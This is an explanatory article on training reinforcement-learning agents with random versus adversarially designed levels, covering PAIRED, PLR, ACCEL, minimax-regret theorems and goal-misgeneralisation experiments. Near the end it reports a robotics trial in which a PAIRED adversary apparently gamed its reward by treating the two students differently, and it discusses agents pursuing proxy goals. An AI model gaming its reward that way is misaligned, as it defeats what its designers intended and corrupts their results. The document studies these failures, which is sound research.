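# Can random training levels match adversarially designed ones in reinforcement learning?

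## Levels, curricula and the three kinds of random sampling

In reinforcement learning, a software agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, collects numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) observed in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that many trained agents fail when their surroundings differ even slightly from those in training. The usual remedy is to vary the training environment, so that a maze-solving agent practises on many mazes and a walking robot on many kinds of ground. Unsupervised environment design (UED) is the research field that automates the choice of these variants. Much of it takes an adversarial approach, seeking out the variants on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. Drawing variants at random is an alternative that takes less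 computation.

A policy is the agent's rule for turning what it observes into actions. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook overview, defines the value function as the expected return from a given state under a given policy; in practice, a neural network learns to predict it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which alternates between playing with the current policy and using that experience to improve it. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move far from the old policy in a single update. The main experiments on level choice all train with PPO, so differences between methods come mostly from the levels rather than the learning algorithm.

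### An environment with free parameters

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced the formal model that the field uses, the underspecified partially observable Markov decision process (UPOMDP). A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and a rule for how actions change the state. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees only part of the state. "Underspecified" means that the designer leaves some features of the environment open, as a set Θ of free parameters.

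Their maze, for example, is a grid of 15 by 15 tiles with a wall around the edge, which leaves 13 × 13 = 169 tiles to fill. The free parameters are the agent's starting tile, the goal tile and the positions of up to 50 further walls. The agent observes a 5-by-5 patch of the grid and the direction it is facing. Its reward is 1 − 0.9 × M/T if it reaches the goal at step M of a possible T, and 0 if it never does.

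Fix every free parameter and the result is one particular maze, a level. Simple counting puts the number of levels in this small grid above 10^47, so no training run can visit more than a sliver of them. Other environments have other parameters. The racing tracks of Jiang and colleagues are curves through up to 12 control points, and Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, describe terrain for four-legged robots with eight numbers, such as slope and stair height, plus a random seed. (The formal definition even lets the parameters change at every time step, but in most experiments a level stays fixed for the whole episode.)

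The agent that trains on the levels is the student. Its regret on a level θ is the gap between the best return any policy could get there and the return its own policy π gets:

regret(π, θ) = max over π* of V(π*, θ) − V(π, θ)

where V is the expected return on that level. Suppose a maze allows 250 steps and its shortest solution takes 25. Ignoring discounting, the best return is 1 − 0.9 × 25/250 = 0.91. A student that wanders and arrives at step 150 gets 0.46, so its regret is 0.45. One that never arrives has a regret of 0.91.

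### Uniform, worst-case and highest-regret levels

Dennis and colleagues compared three rules for choosing the next maze for a student with a given policy, and matched each to an old principle for deciding under ignorance. Uniform random sampling, or domain randomisation (DR), treats all levels as equally likely whatever the student can do, which is Laplace's principle of insufficient reason. A minimax adversary picks the level on which the student's return is lowest, in the spirit of Abraham Wald's maximin rule. A regret-maximising adversary picks the level with the largest regret, which corresponds to Leonard Savage's minimax regret. All three can be described as a teacher that maximises some utility over levels. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes the utility for DR as a constant, so no level scores higher than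 another.

An unsolvable maze shows how the minimax and regret adversaries differ. If there are walls on all four tiles next to the goal, no policy can reach it, so every policy earns 0. This is the best possible result for the minimax adversary, since no return is lower than 0, and four walls are easy to place. The student learns nothing, because its actions don't affect its reward. The regret adversary gains nothing from the same maze, because the best achievable return and the student's return are both 0, which makes the regret 0, the lowest possible value. Only mazes that some policy can solve can produce positive regret. Uniform sampling generates some unsolvable mazes by chance and wastes training on them, but it doesn't favour them.

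The minimax failure also occurs in practice. Dennis and colleagues let an adversary apply extra torques to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. They capped the adversary's strength and raised the cap over 300 training iterations. Once the cap was gone, the minimax adversary drove the robot's reward to zero, where it stayed for the rest of training.

Regret is also attractive for building a curriculum. Because the maze reward shrinks with time, a student that fails outright has a regret of 0.91 on a maze with a 25-step solution but only 0.28 on one that needs 200 steps. Regret is therefore highest on the easiest levels that the student still fails, and as it masters those, harder ones take their place. Calculating regret exactly requires the best possible return on each level. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) points out that this is unknown in complex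 environments, since computing it requires the optimal policy for each level. Practical methods use estimates instead, and much depends on how accurate those are.

### What "random" refers to

Papers in this field use "random" to describe at least three procedures, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

In uniform random sampling, the student trains on levels drawn from a fixed distribution, and its progress does not affect the draw. Someone still has to choose that distribution. Gilewicz and colleagues ran three versions: one drew terrain over the full range of difficulty, one reduced every level to a tenth of its difficulty, and one gave each level a random difficulty. None of these versions selects levels, but they train the student on quite different mixes of difficulty.

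Random curation also begins with random draws. The student then plays the levels, an algorithm scores each one, and training concentrates on the high-scoring levels. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) keeps a buffer of these levels and replays them; its robust version updates the student only on replayed levels. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) introduces Sampling For Learnability (SFL), which scores a level by its learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate. The score is zero if the student always or never solves the level and peaks at 0.25 if the student solves it half the time. By default, SFL draws 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 most learnable, trains the student for 50 rounds on an even mix of these and fresh random levels, and then draws again.

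Random editing, the idea behind ACCEL, starts from levels that have already scored well. It makes a few random changes, such as adding or removing a wall or moving the goal, then scores the altered level and keeps it if the score is high. Parker-Holder and colleagues explicitly assume that regret varies smoothly, so that a level close to a high-regret level is likely to have high regret too. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) notes that under curation with PLR, past levels have no influence on which new ones appear, whereas edits carry forward the structure of earlier high-scoring levels, even though the edits themselves are random.

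A learned generator is a model that builds levels piece by piece instead of sampling them at random, and it learns what to build from the student's estimated regret. The standard example is PAIRED, proposed by Dennis and colleagues, which estimates regret by comparing two students.

| Procedure | Methods | Source of new levels | Selection among levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sampling | DR | Random draws from a fixed distribution | None |
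| Random curation | PLR, robust PLR, SFL | Random draws from a fixed distribution | By score |
| Random editing | ACCEL | Random changes to high-scoring levels, after a simple or random start | By score |
| Learned generator | PAIRED | A model trained to maximise estimated regret | None |

The last two columns can vary independently. Jiang and colleagues introduced the distinction between a generator, which makes levels, and a curator, which picks among them. They also built a hybrid, REPAIRED, that combines PAIRED's generator with a curator. Gilewicz and colleagues tested a version that keeps PAIRED's two-student estimate of regret but replaces its generator with a buffer and random edits.

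A method can therefore be both random and adversarial. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes both robust PLR and ACCEL as adversaries that maximise regret. This is a fair description, because each searches for levels on which the student does badly relative to what is possible, and uses chance only to supply the candidates. There are two comparisons to make, and a method can lose the first but win the second. The first is whether selection improves on plain random draws, and the second is whether a learned generator improves on random draws or edits that have already been through selection.

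### Measuring robustness

The goal of this training is zero-shot transfer. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this as facing test tasks that the agent did not meet in training, with no fine-tuning or time to adapt. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states that the best metric for evaluating it is unclear. Work on level choice mainly uses three metrics.

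The simplest measure is mean success on fresh random levels. It takes little compute and has little noise, but a mean can hide a small set of levels on which the agent nearly always fails. Rutherford and colleagues found this in a simulated robot-navigation task, where all the methods had similar mean success and differed only on their worst levels.

Hand-made levels test how agents handle structure. Dennis and colleagues used mazes such as Four Rooms, 16 Rooms and Labyrinth, which contain long corridors and deliberate dead ends that randomly scattered walls almost never form. Jiang and colleagues tested their racing agents on copies of 20 Formula One circuits, which no curve through 12 control points can reproduce. Rutherford and colleagues object that the choice of test levels is arbitrary, and that success on them is weak evidence about the worst case, which UED is supposed to protect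 against. The objection is sound, but the tests can still be useful. Someone who wants a robot for buildings may reasonably care more about how it handles rooms than how it handles an average scatter of obstacles.

Their own proposal is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which here means the average success rate on the worst α% of levels. They run the trained agent 10 times on each of 10,000 random, solvable levels. They then run it again on the α% where it did worst and report the success rate from this second run. At α = 1, that is an average over the agent's 100 worst levels.

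The second run matters because it keeps bad luck in the first from lowering the agent's score. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time on every level, given four attempts at each, will by luck alone fail all four on one level in sixteen and succeed only once on a quarter of them. Scoring the worst 25% of levels on the same attempts used to pick them gives a success rate of about 19%, when the true rate is 50%. Gilewicz and colleagues give this figure as their reason for ranking levels on one set of episodes and scoring them on another.

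CVaR is the measure closest to the objective of minimax-regret training. On a solvable level where the only outcomes are success and failure, regret roughly equals the failure rate, so a low CVaR means high regret on some levels. But CVaR is an average over a tail rather than the maximum over all levels, and each method is scored on its own worst levels, not a common set. Those levels are also drawn from the random distribution, so maze structures that random sampling never produces are not tested. The choice of measure can change which method does best. On three of the five robots that Gilewicz and colleagues simulated, the curriculum that performed best on random terrain was not the best on structured terrain held out from training.

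### What would count as a match

A fair comparison has to fix the training budget as well as the measure, and papers define that budget differently. Parker-Holder and colleagues compare students after equal numbers of gradient updates, which leaves out the levels that a curation method plays only to score them. Gilewicz and colleagues give each student the same number of environment steps and include the steps used for scoring, which take up a fifth to a quarter of the budget of the buffer methods. They do not count the steps of PAIRED's second student, so PAIRED simulates twice as many steps and takes nearly twice as long. Methods can also be compared by running time. In the timings that Rutherford and colleagues report for single-robot navigation, a run of DR took about 42 minutes, SFL 46 and robust PLR 84. SFL's extra play adds little time because a fast simulator can run thousands of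 levels in parallel and the algorithm computes no gradients for them. It would add more time with a slow simulator.

The level space matters at least as much, because selection can only choose from the levels that are randomly drawn. Jiang and colleagues suggest that random search does well where regret effectively depends on only a few of the free parameters, and they expect it to struggle in larger and more complex spaces.

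The question is whether a student trained on random levels (uniformly sampled, curated or edited) does as well as one trained on levels from a learned generator, given the same level space and the same number of updates, steps or hours. The comparison covers performance on average, on hand-made levels and on the levels each student handles worst.

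## What minimax regret guarantees that average performance does not

The three rules for choosing levels that Dennis and colleagues compared favour different kinds of policy. The table below shows the policy each rule would produce if training worked perfectly. The rules come from decision theory, which studies how to choose when nobody can attach probabilities to the possible states of the world. John Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) was an early axiomatic study of such rules. In level design, the choice is a policy π and the unknown state is the level θ; V is again the expected return.

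| Decision rule | Policy it selects | Matching choice of training levels |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient reason | Highest average of V(π, θ) over all θ | Uniform random draws |
| Maximin | Highest minimum of V(π, θ) over θ | Levels with the lowest return |
| Minimax regret | Lowest maximum of regret(π, θ) over θ | Levels with the highest regret |

Insufficient reason and minimax regret can select different policies. Suppose that 99% of random draws give a common kind of level and 1% give a rare kind, and that the best possible return on either kind is 1. Policy A earns 1 on common levels and 0 on rare ones. Policy B is a little slow on both kinds and earns 0.95 on each. A has the better average, 0.99 against 0.95, so insufficient reason selects A. But A's largest regret is 1 and B's is 0.05, so minimax regret selects B. A's average is one minus the share of rare levels, so B also has the better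 average once rare levels make up more than 5% of draws.

Maximin also selects B in this example, since B's lowest return is 0.95 and A's is 0. If the set also includes one unsolvable level, A and B tie at a lowest return of 0, but minimax regret still selects B.

Dennis and colleagues also prove a general result that covers both of these rules. It applies to any ranking of policies that never puts one policy above another whose worst result beats the first one's best. Apart from a minor condition on ties, any such ranking is equivalent to ranking policies by expected return under some distribution of levels, as long as that distribution may change with the policy being evaluated. Uniform sampling uses the same distribution for every policy, while minimax regret shifts weight towards or away from the level where the policy has its highest regret. The formal difference is therefore whether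 the distribution depends on the student's policy, which is still possible when a method draws its candidate levels at random.

### A policy that succeeds wherever success is possible

The main theoretical argument for regret in the same paper concerns tasks where success and failure are clearly different. Suppose that every achievable return is either a success, between S_min and S_max, or a failure, between F_min and F_max, and that even the worst success beats the best failure. Call the gap between them G = S_min − F_max. Theorem 1 has three conditions:

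- Successes differ from each other by less than the gap: S_max − S_min < G.
- So do failures: F_max − F_min < G.
- Some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible at all.

Under these conditions, every minimax-regret policy also succeeds on every level where success is possible.

To prove this, let π* be the policy in the third condition. On a solvable level π* succeeds, so its regret is at most S_max − S_min. On an unsolvable level every policy fails, so its regret is at most F_max − F_min. Both amounts are smaller than G, so the largest regret of π* is below G, and the largest regret of a minimax-regret policy can be no higher. Failing a solvable level gives a regret of at least G, so no minimax-regret policy can fail one.

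The other two rules lack this property, and Dennis and colleagues give a counterexample for each. In both, a return of 75 to 100 is a success and one of −1 to 0 is a failure. The first counterexample, for maximin, has two levels. One policy earns 0 on both, and another earns 100 on the first level and −1 on the second, where success is impossible. Maximin selects the policy that earns 0 on both because its worst return is higher, so it fails on the only level where success is possible.

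The second counterexample concerns average performance and has five levels. A cautious policy earns 75 on every level. Each of five specialists earns 100 on four levels and 0 on the fifth, and each fails a different level. Under uniform sampling, every specialist averages 80 and beats the cautious policy, even though it fails a level it could have solved. No other fixed distribution of levels makes the cautious policy the best on average either. The five specialists' expected returns have a mean of 80 under any weighting, so at least one specialist always averages 80 or more. Minimax regret selects the cautious policy because its largest regret is 25, while each specialist's is 100.

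But Theorem 1 covers only policies that are certain to succeed or certain to fail on each level. A student that picks one of the five specialists at random before each episode has an expected return of 80 on every level. If regret is calculated from expected returns, as it usually is in this field, this student's regret is 20 everywhere, lower than the cautious policy's 25. The random mixture is therefore better under minimax regret, even though it fails a fifth of the time.

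The conditions on the reward also rule out some ordinary tasks, including the maze from the same paper. Success there earns between 0.1 and almost 1, depending on speed, and failure earns 0. Successes can therefore differ by up to about 0.9, while the slowest success earns only 0.1 more than failure. A maze whose shortest solution takes 240 of 250 steps has a best return of 0.136, so failing it gives a regret of 0.136. A minimax-regret policy may fail that maze if a larger regret is unavoidable on another level. A reward of 1 for every success would satisfy the conditions but remove the speed bonus that makes regret highest on the easiest unsolved levels.

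### Why the equilibrium policy has the smallest worst-case regret

Theorem 1 describes the policy that minimax regret selects but not how to find it. To find it, Dennis and colleagues set up PAIRED as a three-player game. An adversary builds a level, and the student, called the protagonist, and a second student, the antagonist, both play it. The adversary and the antagonist train to increase the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's, while the protagonist trains to decrease this difference.

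Theorem 2 has two assumptions. The three players are in Nash equilibrium, so none can gain by changing strategy alone, and the adversary and antagonist together are a best response to the protagonist, so they could not gain by changing both their strategies at once either. The protagonist then has a minimax-regret policy. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) restates the result in a form equivalent to this:

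π_P ∈ argmin over π of { max over θ and π_A of [ V(π_A, θ) − V(π, θ) ] }

The inner maximum is taken over both antagonists and levels. Since the best antagonist on a level gets the highest achievable return there, this maximum equals the protagonist's largest true regret.

The proof first merges the adversary and the antagonist into a single player who picks a level and an antagonist policy together. The protagonist loses whatever this player wins, so the merged game is two-player and zero-sum. The joint best-response assumption ensures that the original equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the merged game, and the paper then applies the minimax theorem.

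Let v be the payoff at equilibrium. The merged player cannot gain by switching, so v is the largest regret the protagonist's policy can have under any choice of level. The protagonist cannot gain by switching either, so any other policy would have regret of at least v against the merged player's current strategy, and its largest regret must also be at least v. Hence no policy has a smaller largest regret than the protagonist's.

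The joint assumption matters because an ordinary Nash equilibrium can occur even when the protagonist has learned nothing. If neither student ever moves and the adversary builds an unsolvable maze, neither student can score above 0 by changing its policy. The adversary gains nothing by building a different maze, since two students that never move tie on every maze. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium. The joint assumption excludes it because the adversary and antagonist could together switch to a solvable maze and a policy that solves it.

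Without that assumption, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. The protagonist could always copy the antagonist, so the adversary's payoff at equilibrium is at most 0. If any level gave a positive payoff, the adversary would switch to it. How useful this weaker guarantee is depends entirely on how good the antagonist is.

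On any fixed distribution of levels, the policy with the lowest average regret also has the highest average return, because the best achievable return on each level does not depend on the student. A minimax-regret policy therefore has the highest possible average return under the distribution the adversary plays at equilibrium. If a designer knew that distribution, could the student simply train on random draws from it?

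In the five-level example, average return does not distinguish a specialist from the random mixture of specialists. The equilibrium distribution over levels is uniform, and both average 80 under it, but a specialist's largest regret is 100 and the mixture's is 20. An adversary that keeps responding to a specialist would move to the one level it fails. Theorem 2 does not require this response to come from a model that builds levels, and Jiang and colleagues later extended the guarantee to levels that an algorithm selects from random draws.

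### When the two objectives agree

Choosing between policies A and B means trading return on the common levels against return on the rare ones. A third policy, C, earns 1 on both kinds of level. Its average return is 1 and its largest regret is 0, so both objectives select it. In general, a policy that is best on every level has the highest average return under any distribution of levels and no regret on any of them. With unlimited training, uniform sampling would be enough to find such a policy, as long as every level had some chance of appearing, however small.

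The methods then differ only in how fast they learn and what they achieve in finite training. Going from A to C raises the average return by only 0.01, which training noise can easily hide, but it cuts the largest regret from 1 to 0. Uniform sampling gives a student with policy A a rare level once in a hundred draws, while a regret-maximising adversary would give it only rare levels.

Whether something like C exists depends on what the agent can observe, remember and represent. An agent that sees the whole maze can in principle follow the shortest path in every maze. An agent that sees only a 5-by-5 patch has to decide which way to explore first, and a choice that suits one maze may slow it down in another.

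Adding a policy that is best on only some levels can even change which of the other policies minimax regret selects. Suppose there are two levels and two policies. Policy D earns 0.6 on the first level and 0.2 on the second, and policy E earns 0.3 and 0.4. D's largest regret is 0.2 and E's is 0.3, so minimax regret selects D. Now add policy F, which earns 0 on the first level and 0.8 on the second. The best return on the second level rises to 0.8, which raises D's largest regret to 0.6 and E's to 0.4. F's largest regret is 0.6, so minimax regret now selects E. Adding F does not change the average returns of D and E, which are 0.4 and 0.35.

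Decision theorists call this a failure of independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) reports that critics have recognised the weakness since Leonard Savage's original 1951 paper on minimax regret. Savage first gave axioms under which a decision maker must act as if maximising expected utility in 1954. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) treats the failure as well known and develops a version of minimax regret from modified axioms. Other axioms, such as Jörg Stoye's set of eight, lead to minimax regret, so axioms alone won't settle which rule to use. In level design, this failure means that the target depends on which policies count as achievable. If a stronger antagonist finds a trick that works on one kind of level, a different student policy may become the minimax-regret one, even if no single policy can combine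 that trick with good play on other levels.

### Goal misgeneralisation as a test

Rare levels matter most when a student can do well on all the common ones for the wrong reason. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that keep their skills in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal. Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. Going to the corner then earns almost as much reward in training as going to the cheese. A mouse that goes to the corner is following a version of policy A, and one that goes to the cheese is following policy C.

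*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* compares the two objectives directly. It calls a level non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy goal (reach the corner) is also optimal for the true goal (reach the cheese). A level is distinguishing, by a margin m, if some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls more than m short of the best true return. A share α of the training levels is distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. In deployment, the share of distinguishing levels rises to β. The worrying case is when α is near 0 and β is near 1.

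Training is never perfect, so the definitions allow for an error ε:

- A policy satisfies approximate maximum expected value if its average return on the fixed training distribution is within ε of the highest possible average.
- A policy satisfies approximate minimax expected regret if its largest expected regret, over every possible distribution of levels, is within ε of the smallest achievable.

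When returns are scaled between 0 and 1 and α ≤ ε, the first theorem guarantees that some policy meets the average-return standard, pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment, and falls more than βm short of the best true return there. The proof constructs a policy that follows the proxy on every level. This policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. For example, if one training maze in a thousand has its cheese away from the corner, a policy that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.001 on average. The theorem establishes only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on what the network tends to learn first.

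The second theorem is that every policy within ε of minimax expected regret is also within ε of the best true return in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. The policy observes the level in this part of the study, so one policy can be optimal on all levels and the smallest achievable maximum regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on each level, and therefore on any mixture of levels. Conversely, any policy within ε of the best return under every distribution is also within ε of minimax expected regret. If the adversary falls up to δ short of the strongest response, the bound becomes ε + δ.

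The same ε is much harder to reach in the second theorem than in the first. Policy A, for example, is within 0.01 of the best average but 1 away from the best worst-case regret. The second theorem shows what follows if training succeeds at this harder task, but experiments are needed to find out whether real methods do.

### Experiments with rare levels

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses three kinds of maze, each a 13-by-13 grid with random walls that the agent can see in full. In Cheese in the Corner, the distinguishing levels have the cheese away from the top-left corner. In Cheese on a Dish, the proxy goal is to reach a dish, and the distinguishing levels separate the dish from the cheese. In Keys and Chests, the agent earns reward by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key makes sense.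 The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that has learned to value keys for themselves wastes time collecting them.

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in the training distribution from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0% and 100% as baselines, and tested the trained agents on distinguishing levels. They compared uniform sampling with robust PLR and ACCEL. None of these methods uses a learned generator, so the experiment tests whether selecting random levels by regret helps. They scored levels for selection in two ways. One score subtracts the student's current average return on a level from the highest return achieved in any attempt at that level. The other replaces that highest return with the exact optimum from a graph algorithm, which would be unavailable in most real tasks.

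| Environment | Uniform random sampling | Robust PLR and ACCEL |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Pursues the proxy until the share reaches about 10% | All versions robust at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | Robust from about 1% | Robust at some shares where uniform sampling fails |
| Keys and Chests | Pursues the proxy until the share reaches about 10% | ACCEL with exact optima robust at every positive share tested; ACCEL with estimated optima worse than uniform sampling |

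ACCEL with exact optima was robust in all three environments at every positive share, down to 1 in 100,000. Robust PLR with estimated optima was the least robust of the regret methods overall. Agents trained with uniform sampling were competent even when they failed. They still did well on non-distinguishing levels, and on distinguishing ones they went efficiently to the corner or the dish. Maps of performance for each cheese position show that some regret-trained agents also still fail at certain positions.

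ACCEL can work with so few useful levels by copying the ones it finds. In the two cheese environments, a run trains on 200 million steps, or about 1.6 million rollouts of 128 steps. If each rollout uses a new level and 1 in 100,000 levels is distinguishing, uniform sampling produces about 16 distinguishing levels in the entire run. ACCEL draws roughly as many fresh levels, but once a distinguishing level enters its buffer with a high score, ACCEL can replay it and fill the buffer with edited copies. In the main experiments, the edits moved walls or the mouse but never the cheese, so these copies were still distinguishing. With edits that made most copies revert to the non-distinguishing kind, ACCEL became less robust, which suggests that much of its robustness came from copying distinguishing levels.

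Every method trained for the same number of steps, but the regret methods also played levels just to score them and took about twice as long in the cheese environments. To see whether uniform sampling could catch up with more time, the researchers extended its training in Cheese on a Dish, where it had done best. At a share of 1 in 1,000, the agent gradually stopped pursuing the proxy after the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps left it less robust than most of the regret methods were at 200 million. The experiment was small, with three runs per setting, but extra computing time does not seem to explain the difference.

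The thresholds for uniform sampling vary with the setup. In Cheese on a Dish, the observation encoded the dish six times and the cheese once, which biased the student towards the proxy. When each was encoded once, every method, including uniform sampling, was fairly robust even at small shares. The study also cites an earlier experiment by Langosco di Langosco and colleagues in a modified version of the video game CoinRun, where a 2% share was enough to prevent the problem. A designer cannot tell in advance which case applies, because the proxy goal is usually unknown until the agent has failed.

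Maximin performed worst. To test it, the researchers changed only the score in robust PLR and ACCEL, using the negative of the student's return. In Cheese in the Corner, unsolvable mazes filled about 80% of the buffer for most training distributions, whereas they make up about 18% of random non-distinguishing draws. The students did badly on both distinguishing and non-distinguishing levels. Selecting hard levels by return alone ruined training, so the benefit of the regret methods came from selecting for regret.

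### What the guarantee assumes

The theorems use true regret, whereas practical methods rely on estimates, which can be biased. In Keys and Chests, a student rarely achieves a high return by chance on a level with only 3 chests, so the highest recorded return understates what is possible there, and the regret estimated from it is too low. ACCEL with this estimate failed to favour the distinguishing levels and performed worse than uniform sampling. The study attributes this to ACCEL's flexibility, which made it more susceptible to biased estimates. With exact optima, the same algorithm succeeded in this environment at every positive share.

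They also assume an equilibrium or a close approximation to one, and Dennis and colleagues caution that learning with several agents may not converge. A flattened training curve is weak evidence that the student has reached an equilibrium, because the curve could equally have flattened because the adversary stopped finding the student's weaknesses, as with the two idle students and the unsolvable maze.

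If the agent can't see the whole level, even a perfect equilibrium may guarantee little about deployment. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* shows that its bound then grows by the difference between the smallest achievable worst-case regret and the smallest achievable regret in deployment. For example, if two levels look the same to the agent and make a worst-case regret of 0.3 unavoidable, the agent can also have a regret of 0.3 on unambiguous deployment levels and still satisfy minimax regret. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) found that learning can then stall, because the adversary keeps choosing levels where regret cannot fall further.

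Finally, the guarantee covers only levels in the space that the adversary can search. The Formula One circuits that Jiang and colleagues used as tests lie outside the space of their training tracks, so good driving there is an empirical finding, not a consequence of the theorem. A method may also fail to reach some levels within the space. In the goal-misgeneralisation experiments, when the share of distinguishing levels was 0%, robust PLR had none to select, and ACCEL could produce them only when its edits could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests.

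When the researchers placed the cheese only in a region around the corner in distinguishing training levels, then tested with cheese anywhere, the regret methods still generalised in some cases, while uniform sampling did badly for every size of region. All of this assumes that the reward is correct on the rare levels. A designer who never thought about those levels may have specified the wrong reward for them, and a method that seeks them out would then train the student on that mistake more often than uniform sampling would.

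## Training an adversary to generate levels

PAIRED turns the three-player game behind Theorem 2 into a training algorithm by using a level generator trained with reinforcement learning as the adversary. The generator's actions place objects in an empty maze, and its reward is the gap between the returns of the two students who then play there.

### One round of PAIRED

In the maze experiment of Dennis and colleagues, a round of training has four steps:

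1. The generator builds a maze, one object at a time. At each step it observes the grid so far, the step number and 50 random numbers that change with every maze, which let it build different ones. It then picks one of the 169 tiles. The first pick places the agent, the second the goal, and each of the next 50 a wall. A wall on an occupied tile has no effect, so a maze can have fewer than 50.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the finished maze several times.
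3. The algorithm subtracts the protagonist's mean return from the antagonist's best return. The result is the estimated regret.
4. All three networks update by PPO. The generator's reward is the estimated regret, which arrives once, after the maze is complete.

In the formal algorithm, both students also train on the estimated regret, with opposite signs. When Dennis and colleagues gave them the ordinary maze reward instead, the students learned to solve longer mazes. The ordinary reward is less noisy, and it creates the same incentives on any given maze because neither student can affect the other's return. The students in the transfer tests still trained on regret, the setting that did best on a separate set of validation mazes.

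Using the antagonist's best attempt brings the regret estimate closer to one based on an optimal policy. Suppose both students solve a maze half the time, make four attempts each and earn 1 for a success. The antagonist succeeds at least once in 15 cases out of 16, so the estimate averages 0.94 − 0.5 = 0.44. If some policy always solves the maze, the true regret is 0.5, so this estimate is closer than the difference between the students' average returns, which is 0. However, lucky attempts also raise the estimate. If a coin toss inside the environment decided every attempt, no policy could succeed more than half the time and the true regret would be 0, but the estimate would still average 0.44.

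### Why easy levels should come first

The maze reward includes a speed bonus, so regret is highest on the easiest mazes that a student still fails. PAIRED's estimate of regret is high only where the antagonist succeeds, so the generator gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the antagonist solves and the protagonist fails. Dennis and colleagues compare this to psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", the range of tasks just beyond what a learner can do alone.

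This argument depends on the speed bonus. With a flat reward for success, the generator would favour easier mazes only if the antagonist solved them more reliably. The argument also depends on the protagonist learning to solve the easy mazes it fails at first.

### The maze experiment of 2020

Dennis and colleagues trained students with PAIRED, minimax training and uniform random sampling, using five random seeds for each method. Every student had ten trials in each test maze. In Labyrinth, PAIRED students reached the goal in 40% of trials, minimax students in 10% and uniformly trained students in none. In Maze, another hand-made layout, PAIRED students reached the goal in 18% of trials and the others never did. PAIRED students also did much better than the others in 16 Rooms. On two easier tests that changed only the number of walls, all the methods did well, although minimax training was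 weaker with 50 walls.

The training mazes suggest why. Under PAIRED, the shortest route from start to goal grew longer during training, and the students learned to solve longer mazes than students trained with either of the other methods. PAIRED's generator also tended to put walls close around the agent, so what the agent saw in its small field of view resembled the inside of a real maze.

However, each percentage comes from only 50 trials by five students, so 40% could mean that two students always solved Labyrinth and three never did. A bigger problem, which Jiang and colleagues point out, is that the uniform sampler placed 25 walls, while PAIRED's generator could place 50. When they gave both methods 50, PAIRED did worse than uniform sampling. They attribute this to the random mazes having enough structure at that density to train a robust student. With 25 walls each, uniform sampling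 had a mean return of 0.4 across eight test mazes after 250 million steps, and PAIRED had 0.2. The 2020 students had trained for about 3 billion steps, so the two studies are not directly comparable. Still, much of PAIRED's original lead may have come from having more walls to place.

Dennis and colleagues also tried to improve the antagonist, since a weak one limits the regret that the algorithm can detect. One version used a population of students and compared the best with the average. Another, Flexible PAIRED, treated whichever of two students did better on a level as the antagonist. Both did worse than ordinary PAIRED but better than minimax training and uniform sampling. In both versions the adversary has no fixed antagonist to coordinate with, although Theorem 2 assumes that the two coordinate.

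PAIRED also did better than minimax training on the simulated hopping robot, where the adversary applied torques to the joints. When the researchers changed the robot's mass and friction after training, the PAIRED students performed better than the minimax students. But no students trained on random torques, so this experiment compares two adversarial objectives and doesn't show whether random levels would have done as well.

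### Problems with the objective

Some of PAIRED's failures would remain even if the generator maximised its reward perfectly, because that reward, the estimated regret, increases with the performance gap between the two students, whatever causes the gap.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of researchers' accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, describe a failed robotics trial of PAIRED. The adversary was rewarded for the gap between the scores of two students, the protagonist and the antagonist, and could change the resistance of a robot's joints during an episode. It appeared to tell the students apart, applying much stronger forces to the protagonist and making the task easier for the antagonist. This widened the gap but gave the protagonist nothing useful to learn. The researchers never established how the adversary distinguished the students. The two may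 have begun to visit different states, so that the current state identified the student. This could not happen in the published hopper experiment, because the adversary observed only the time step and both students received the same torques.

Completing the maze before either student enters it also prevents this kind of discrimination during play. But the generator can still choose mazes that suit the antagonist, and it gets no reward for mazes that the antagonist can't solve. Suppose the goal is behind a locked door and neither student has learned to fetch the key. Both students fail, so the estimated regret is 0, even though the protagonist's true regret is high. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* studies such mazes, where the levels that require the key are potentially the hardest to learn.

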